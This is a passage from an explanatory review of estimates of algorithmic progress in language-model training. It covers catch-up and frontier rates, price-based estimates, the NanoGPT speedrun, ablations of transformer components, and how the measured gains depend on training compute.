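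The table contains three kinds of range. In the first two rows, each range runs from the lowest to the highest end of the 95% confidence intervals for the three Llama families. The next two rows give ordinary 95% intervals, and the last row gives the spread of results across capability levels.

Direct observation applies the fixed-threshold approach to narrow bands of capability. The median estimate was 10x per year, but small changes in the bands changed the estimates a lot. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 units to 1.4–1.7 units lowered the estimate from 300x to 10x per year, although 0.1 units is only about two months of progress for the best models.

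The main analysis excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of larger models. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x per year. However, developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the researchers couldn't cleanly separate distilled models from the rest.

The researchers also compared models that had used similar amounts of compute. Capability at a fixed budget rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units per year, with a median of 0.4, reasonably close to the 0.3 units from the main method. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied fixed budgets with a much larger sample of about 7,000 models and model versions, but the figures given here are for attainable scores rather than rates of progress. They estimated that good post-training can bring a model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining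 to 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

### Scher's estimate of 16x to 60x per year

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. He then applied the fixed-threshold approach to a dozen capability levels.

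The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x per year across score levels, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the logarithms gave 57x, which the title rounds to 60x. The average is higher mainly because of extreme results. The compute needed to reach 45 points fell by about 30,000x per year, compared with only 2x for 50 points. One such result can raise the average a lot but hardly affects the median, so 16x is the better summary. After also considering other studies, Scher guessed 20x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

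Scher checked the result against two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded its capabilities with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of 11x, or about 46x per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the same tests, so some of the saving in training required more computation per answer.

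One critic objected that the result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any competent developer could match these models with much less compute. The critic argued that catching up with Grok or Llama should be measured separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x per year and the median stayed at 16x. Scher also pointed out that three capability levels that didn't involve either model had rates of 16x to 26x. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but said that 57x to 44x is a large change from removing two models.

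This reply answers the specific objection but not the general problem of missing models. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it isn't in the data because no good compute estimate exists. Starting from o1 would make the measured decline in compute smaller. The critic also thought the gains were exaggerated because newer models were trained for benchmarks and reasoned for longer. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13x over the next year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20x.

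### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher's figure and the direct observations in the table measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model had before. It is harder to measure because doing so requires knowing how well the old methods would have worked with today's compute, and developers rarely spend large budgets on outdated methods.

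Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier. A follower can train on the output of a better model, which the leader cannot do. The follower also knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader reached it. And a developer trying to be first may accept an inefficient training run, which later developers can easily improve on.

Selection adds to the difference. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer vary greatly in efficiency, even after adjusting for compute and release date. Those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. As developers release more models, the record for efficiency will keep rising even if the average stays the same, and a line through the record holders will show this rise as progress.

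In the same researchers' data, progress shared by all developers was about 3.4x a year, while the compute needed to reach a fixed low score on MMLU-Pro fell 7x a year among major developers and roughly 90x a year when small developers were included.

At the frontier, the best score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Progress shared across developers added 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

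This result has two weaknesses. First, it relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, though compute remained the largest factor when the researchers left out such estimates. Second, they excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Better methods can also advance the frontier without a larger training run. OpenAI made its next major model, GPT-5, more capable than GPT-4.5 with less training compute by focusing on post-training a smaller model.

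Frontier progress isn't always slower. If extra compute improves performance very little at the frontier, an old method could need an enormous amount of compute to match a new one, so the measured gain would be large.

### Estimates from time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5x per year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. They use METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. The interval reflects uncertainty about both the trend in horizons and the effect of compute on them.

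The estimated effect of compute is the weak point, because it is based on 30 data points from only two model families. METR's direct tests of the Llama models were also less careful than its usual ones.

Updated horizon measurements change the answer considerably, and the result depends on the period used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that horizons on METR's newer set of tasks doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. Combined with Whitfill and colleagues' figure for the effect of compute and fourfold yearly growth in compute, the longer trend implies algorithmic gains of 4.3x per year and the recent one nearly 18x.

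### Estimates from prices

Researchers can use prices to measure progress when data on training compute is missing. If two models get the same score and the newer one costs less to run, it probably does fewer or cheaper operations. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It then estimates how fast the total cost of getting a given score fell.

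Prices also depend on profit margins and chip costs. To reduce the influence of margins, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep prices near costs. They then adjusted for cheaper hardware. The table shows yearly reductions with 90% intervals for GPQA Diamond and for a set of mock papers for AIME, a mathematics competition. "Best-value models" are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

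| Models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) |
| Best-value open models | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) |
| Best-value open models, after hardware adjustment | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |
| All open models, after hardware adjustment | 0.85x (0.4x to 1.7x) | 1.9x (0.96x to 3.6x) |

Their estimate that algorithms contribute about 3x per year comes from the third row. The last row shows how much this estimate depends on which models are included. Across all open models, the results for both tests are compatible with no progress. The researchers attribute this to many developers aiming for speed or for skills outside these tests, which makes price on one benchmark a poor measure of their work.

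The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. The researchers assume that hardware costs fall by 30% per year, but in the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30% per year. That improvement would reduce costs by only 23%, and using 23% instead would raise the estimate for GPQA Diamond from 3.2x to 3.5x.

Rates also vary with the level of performance. Prices, unadjusted for margins and hardware, fell by 31x per year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by 1.7x per year for those in the lowest.

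Some studies find that prices per token have fallen faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports drops of more than 10x at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often write many more tokens per question, so the cost of an answer can fall more slowly than the price of a token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoid this problem by counting tokens.

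Their result still isn't an estimate of training efficiency, since developers often use more training compute to get a model that is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 3x figure next to the eight-month halving time for pretraining and a guess of about 4x per year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These numbers are close, but the 3x figure is for running models and the halving time is for training them to predict text, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

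### Reasoning models and post-training

The best-known estimate of the gain from a single post-training advance is for reasoning models. In an August 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved scores on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH by as much as using about 10x more training compute would have. On some benchmarks, this made them as big an improvement as the transformer. The 10x is a one-time gain, not a yearly rate, and it excludes the extra compute these models use to write out their reasoning.

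There is no reliable estimate of how fast post-training as a whole improves each year. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3x per year, but without any reasoning. Benchmark studies include the effect of post-training on scores but usually leave out the compute it used, because developers publish little about it. This makes heavily post-trained models seem to have reached their scores with less compute than they did.

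This error was probably small for most models before 2025. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the MIRI analysis, though Grok 4 was an exception. The error grows as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Leaving out reasoning models, as Mertens and colleagues did, avoids the error but excludes one of the largest recent improvements.

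### A direct comparison and an overall guess

Epoch AI's newsletter of February 2026 compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer model did much better on MMLU. The trend in MMLU scores with compute across OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models shows roughly how much more compute would have produced the same improvement. Spread over the time between the two releases, this amounts to a compute saving of 2x to 5x per year.

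Over 5.2 years, a gain of 2x per year compounds to about 40x, and 5x per year to about 4,000x. Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Matching gpt-oss-20b with the older approach would therefore have taken between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

The comparison could understate or overstate the compute saving. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so attributing their higher scores to compute alone overstates its effect and makes the saving look too small. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering and may have learned from larger models, which makes its own training run look unusually efficient.

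Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter and led both Epoch AI studies of language models, guesses that the overall rate of progress is about 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This estimate includes post-training and its compute. It is a personal judgement that Ho says might change from day to day, but very different methods also give rates of at least 2x per year, which supports the low end of the range.

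A rate of 10x per year is hard to reconcile with how little some designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at this rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the visible differences between the two can explain a gain that large. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a reply to the newsletter, puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6x per year when data and model size stay the same.

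## Which innovations produced the gains?

Researchers have tested the visible differences between old and new language models one at a time to measure how much compute each saves. The transformer gives the largest measured gain, and most other single changes give less than 2x. Nearly all of these experiments use very small models, so the gains may differ in large ones.

### The transformer

Most language models before 2017 were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The transformer replaces their running memory with attention, which lets the network draw directly on any earlier token. The transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes good use of parallel chips.

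Ho and colleagues estimated the gain statistically by adding to their formula a constant that multiplies only the predicted loss of transformers. They fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models. Transformers had a 4.6% lower loss than other models with the same size, training data and publication date (95% interval: 3.0% to 7.0%). Achieving even this small reduction by scaling takes a lot of compute because the scaling exponents in the fit are low. With the preprint's values, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 1.7%, so a 4.6% reduction takes almost three doublings. The median estimate of the gain is 7.2x (95% interval: 3.3x to 45.7x). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000x total, or nearly two years of average progress.

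Other comparisons give higher numbers. Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer from 2017 matched a recurrent network from 2014 at translating English into French with 61x less compute. They compared complete systems about three years apart, so the 61x also includes other improvements made in between. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60x estimate for the transformer to Ho and colleagues, but this seems to be Hernandez and Brown's figure, which Ho and colleagues quote.) According to Gundlach and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers at 20x to 50x for models trained with about 10^19 FLOP. In Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments on much smaller models, an early transformer was only about 6x as efficient as an LSTM. The estimates differ partly because the transformer's advantage grows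 with compute.

### Smaller changes

To measure the smaller changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text and replaced one component at a time. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions reached. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, far worse than that of any useful language model.

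| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler formula, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, with a separate step size for each parameter, instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
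| Activation function, the non-linear step between layers | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training | Any of three common schedules instead of another | under 1.05x |

Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's representation. Rotary encoding instead rotates parts of the representation by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the result of comparing two tokens depends on the distance between them. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.7x from rotary encoding, while Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *Rotary Embeddings*, found 1.1x to 1.3x. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on the length of the text, and they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens.

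SwiGLU computes two versions of a layer's output and uses one to scale the other. This requires more parameters, but the 1.17x gain already accounts for them. The figure for AdamW is less certain because SGD is so hard to tune. AdamW was no better than the original Adam in these experiments.

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters. It averages recent adjustments to a matrix and rescales the result so that the change is about equally large in every direction. Calculating the rescaling exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, reports that training with Muon takes about 1.5x less data than training with Adam and that Muon adds less than 2% to the training time. For a model of fixed size, 1.5x less data means about 1.5x less compute.

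Gundlach and colleagues took their figures for two further innovations from other researchers' work. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, once used whole words or single characters but now mostly use pieces of words. Ali and colleagues (2024) found in *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training* that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, which suggests a gain of up to 1.68x. Gundlach and colleagues consider this estimate too uncertain to include in their main totals.

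A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than 2x. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme et al., 2021) found slightly less than 2x. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff et al., 2024) reported larger gains, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

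### Why the gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four older components: GeLU, LayerNorm after each block, sinusoidal encoding and an early learning-rate schedule. The separate gains from replacing these components multiply to 3.55x, but the modern transformer was only 1.33x as efficient as the retro one.

The same discrepancy explains why the predicted gain over the LSTM, 21.7x, is larger than the measured 7.9x. The 21.7x figure is the product of the predicted 3.55x and the gain of about 6x from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so nearly all of the error comes from the four smaller changes.

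For example, suppose that two components halve the compute needed, but only if a model has both. Removing either one doubles the compute, so separate ablations show a 2x gain for each, and multiplying these gives 4x. But removing both also only doubles the compute, so the true combined gain is 2x, and the 4x estimate counts the same saving twice.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiments. They compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine. How well an optimizer works, for example, depends on the architecture. Adam saves compute in transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

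Ablations can also understate gains. If two components together halve the compute needed, but either alone is enough to do so, removing just one doesn't increase the compute needed. Each component then seems to have no effect.

The size of the shortfall is unclear. The figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted through models of several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, the gain was 2.7x over the retro transformer and 5.9x over the LSTM. These figures imply a gain of only 2.2x from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55x gives a predicted combined gain of 7.8x, not far above the measured 5.9x. The combined gain is smaller than the product with both methods, but the gap is large only with the fitted lines.

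Multiplying the 7.9x measured in very small models by 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for tokenizers gives about 76x. This total may be too high, yet it is far below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 3,360x at 2023 levels of compute, but the smaller changes and mixture-of-experts contribute a factor of only about 2.6. The rest comes from the transformer and from the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data, and both of these gains grow with compute.

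### The NanoGPT speedrun

Small improvements can still add up when researchers keep finding new ones. The best public record of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to Jordan, the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, which matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). Contestants can change almost anything except the sequence of training and test tokens, and must show with repeated runs that the average loss meets the target.

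The May 2024 baseline took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, contestants needed 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record, 6.7 seconds in October 2026, which is about 400 times as fast as the baseline. The table shows the largest single improvements.

| Date | Change | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate and rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 min | 1.4x |
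| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 1.3x |
| October 2024 | New activation function, extra normalization and other changes to the network | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 1.5x |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, with smaller adjustments | 10.8 to 8.2 min | 1.3x |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over long texts | 7.2 to 5.0 min | 1.4x |
| By October 2026 | A bundle of changes, including less precise arithmetic and a large table of word sequences | 67.6 to 39.9 s | 1.7x |
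| October 2026 | Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 6.0x |

Progress between late 2024 and the last two records was much more gradual. In Brunborg's list, the time fell from 214 to 67.6 seconds, a 3.2x speed-up. No single record cut the time by more than about 8%, and most cut it by less than 2%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes in 2025. The largest saved about 4 seconds each. Changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and better engineering saved about 9.

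METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their techniques. By then the record time was 1.43 minutes, a total speed-up of 31x. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. About a third of the later records were inventions.

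Unlike the gains from the ablations, these three factors multiply to roughly the total, because each record measures a change on top of all the previous ones. However, the gain credited to a change can depend on when someone added it. Muon might have saved more or less time if it had come after the network changes instead of before them.

Improvements don't seem to have become much harder to find. METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. The average percentage gain per record has stayed steady, and the effort per record apparently has too. These effort estimates are very rough because they rely on the two interviews and a language model's assessment of the code.

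Unlike most of the other records, the latest one gives the network hints about which token comes next. Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations and learns how much to rely on them. On passages from books such as *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, but most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases. The sixfold speed-up is a weak guide to how much better the network learns, because the table covers far more text than the network trains on.

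### From the speedrun to large models

A technique that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one that is a thousand times larger. Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't scale, such as a cap on the raw scores that the network gives to possible next tokens. But Jordan also used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction, a saving of 2.5x. In the speedrun itself, the same recipe was about 3.5x as fast as the baseline. The baselines differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the gain remains at twelve times the size.

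Muon has spread much further. METR notes that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. This is good evidence that Muon works at large scale, though not that it still saves 1.5x there.

The contest also leaves out progress from better training data and tokenizers, which its rules exclude, and from post-training, which it doesn't involve. In January 2025, a contestant used a more efficient tokenizer with almost half the vocabulary and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but the result didn't count because it changed the tokens. Because the contest ranks entries by time, some records reflect faster software rather than fewer operations.

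Two analyses that METR cites find that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance has fallen by about 1.6x to 1.7x per year since the model was first trained in 2019. This is well below the roughly 3x per year that Ho and colleagues estimate for pretraining, but a contest at a fixed small scale can't capture gains that appear only in larger models.

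## Do the gains depend on how much compute is used?

Some of the largest gains depend on how much compute is used. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced, grows with training compute. Most later changes to the transformer save a similar share of compute at every scale tested. A developer whose compute budget grows each year therefore gains more from an old idea like the transformer, and researchers who estimate progress from publication dates can count this as new progress.

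### Two methods with different exponents

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above its minimum. Suppose that it equals a₁ × C^(−p₁) for an old method and a₂ × C^(−p₂) for a new one, where C is training compute and p₁ and p₂ are the scaling exponents. If the new method uses compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C_old to reach the same loss:

a₁ × C_old^(−p₁) = a₂ × C^(−p₂)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

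gain = (a₁/a₂)^(1/p₁) × C^(p₂/p₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.1 and the new method's coefficient is 7% lower, the gain is (1/0.93)^10, or about 2. The gain grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

In the latest revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues report a coefficient of 39.7 and an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, and 86.2 and 0.093 for modern transformers. With these values, the gain is proportional to C^0.39, so using ten times as much compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. The table uses these rounded constants, so its results differ somewhat from the researchers' own.

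| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6x |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37x |
| 10^19 | 2 × 10^21 | 220x |
| 10^21 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,300x |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. When the exponents are unequal, the gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. If the LSTM uses 10^21 FLOP, the gain is only about 180x, because the matching transformer is far smaller than the one in the last row.

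### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web text. They used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each architecture, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, then fitted a line to predict the best rate for any size. According to Epoch AI, the experiments in the paper's first version used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, but the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. The revision adds larger LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

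The transformer's gain was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29x at a lower loss. Extending the fitted lines gives a gain of about 77x at the typical compute of notable models in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352x at the 2023 level. The 352x figure applies to an early transformer, without later improvements to its components and with the balance of parameters and data that developers used before Chinchilla.

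The later improvements barely changed the exponent, which is 0.089 for the "retro" transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the combined gain from these improvements as constant. By the formula above, however, even this small difference in exponents would double the gain between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP, and the effect would grow with further extrapolation.

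### The Chinchilla correction

A gain can also change with scale even when the architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla experiments showed that both should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error by taking the Chinchilla scaling law as true. They found the loss that a developer would get by following the older rule, and then the least compute that could reach that loss. Their formulas give these results:

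| Compute under the older rule (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 560 | 2.6x |
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0x |
| 10^22 | 1 | 3.4x |
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 18x |

The older rule is almost exactly right near 10^19 FLOP. It makes models too small below that level and much too large above it. At the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, correcting the rule gives a 3.7x gain.

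*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites later research that attributes the mistake to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period. The paper suggests that nobody corrected the mistake until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule exactly, but they did not always do so. For a run as large as DeepMind's Gopher, the rule recommends about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and the formula gives a gain of 13x. Gopher was much smaller than that and trained on more text, so correcting the balance between parameters and text would have given a gain of only about 3.4x.

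### Adding up the gains to 2023

The 352x from the transformer and the 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction multiply to about 1,300x. Including the 2.6x from mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes brings the total to 3,360x. Because the factors multiply, shares of the total have to be calculated from logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360x over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1x per year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 2.8x.

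Much of the commentary on this paper quotes its first version, which gave gains of 6.3x and 26x instead of 7.9x and 29x, and a total of 6,930x by 2023. That version also extrapolated to 21,400x by 2025, the source of the "over 20,000x" figure in Epoch AI's newsletter. The total for 2023 fell by half between versions, even though the measured gains at small scale rose slightly.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how gains that grow with compute can look like continuing progress. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 compute levels and 10N times as efficient at 2025 levels, and that nobody invents anything in between. A method that attributes all efficiency gains to the passage of time would show another tenfold improvement over those seven years, or 1.4x per year.

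This could plausibly explain part of Ho and colleagues' result, but the similarity of the two annual rates is weak evidence for it, because their estimate is very uncertain and includes gains from better data, which the 3,360x figure leaves out.

### The choice of reference

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

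The two results describe the same models. Compute for notable models grew by about 4.1x per year, and 4.1^0.39 is about 1.7, so growth in compute alone is enough to produce a rise of roughly this size. If compute kept growing at that pace, progress measured against an LSTM could continue at the same rate without anyone finding a better method.

The zero in this example depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts saves 2x at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that find larger gains, which grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but if either is right, the same series of models would also show progress when measured against dense transformers.

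Estimates from capability indices have a similar weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues model capability as k × ln C + b, where C is compute, and assume that better algorithms and data raise only b. If these improvements raised k instead, each model's gain would depend on its compute. Testing this would require models with equally advanced algorithms but very different amounts of compute. The researchers had too few such models, so they left the test for future work.

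### Gains that don't compound

Annual gains multiply only if they apply to the same thing. Suppose that developers improve efficiency tenfold at following instructions in one year, tenfold at mathematics in the next and tenfold at programming in the third. Each year's measurement is correct, but no task can be learned with a thousandth of the compute it once required. A forecast that multiplies the three numbers would greatly overstate progress.

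A technique that helped a small model may do nothing for a much larger one, or it may improve scores on a test that no longer matters. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that it is best not to filter when there is enough compute.

This is a good objection to compounding short-term gains over many years, but it doesn't apply to every innovation. Transformers still beat older LSTMs, and the Chinchilla correction matters more in large runs than in small ones. Comparing a complete old method with a complete new one, on a task that still matters at a relevant scale, avoids the problem because it includes only gains that have lasted.

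### How fragile is the extrapolation?

The largest experimental runs used about 10^18 FLOP, while the estimate for 2023 assumes about 10^22. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation from a single study "heroic" and points out that how strongly the gains depend on scale might itself change with scale.

In the latest revision, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. They made this difference 25% smaller or larger and recalculated the gain for 2023.

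| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total gain for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485x to 35,860x |
| Coefficient of the power law | 17x to 2.16 million x |

The first row is the more useful test because fixing the coefficient rotates the line around a point at 1 FLOP, which also changes the predicted losses in the range where researchers have measurements. The first row still spans a 74-fold range, but over 11 years that is a difference between 1.8x and 2.6x per year. In every case, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction contributed most of the total.

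The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001. The larger risk is that the LSTM was badly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a strong recipe from 2017 and improved it for this task. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

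The result also applies only to older LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared dense transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs with up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. They can process a text in parallel during training, as transformers do, and the compute they need grows more slowly with the text's length. The xLSTM is too recent to serve as a baseline for 2012, but its results show that recurrent networks don't have to scale badly.

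### Do other studies find different exponents?

The conventional view is that changing the architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that loss fell with more training data at almost the same exponent, about 0.066, for LSTMs and another type of recurrent network. It also reports similar exponents for the optimizers SGD and Adam, 0.094 and 0.095. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in machine translation between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

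These results are weaker evidence against scale dependence than they seem. Neither study compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer, and both measured how loss falls with data rather than with compute. Two architectures can need the same amount of data but different amounts of compute. In the 2017 study, the best model size grew as D^0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and D^0.78 for four-layer ones, where D is the amount of data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, it grows as D^1.69 and D^1.78, so the deeper networks need a slightly larger increase in compute for the same improvement.

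In a closer comparison, Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of audio. The compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, and LSTMs were better at small sizes. This supports the direction of Gundlach and colleagues' finding, but the effect is much weaker. With these exponents, ten times as much compute multiplies the transformer's gain by 1.5 instead of 2.4, and five orders of magnitude more compute multiplies it by 8 instead of nearly 90.

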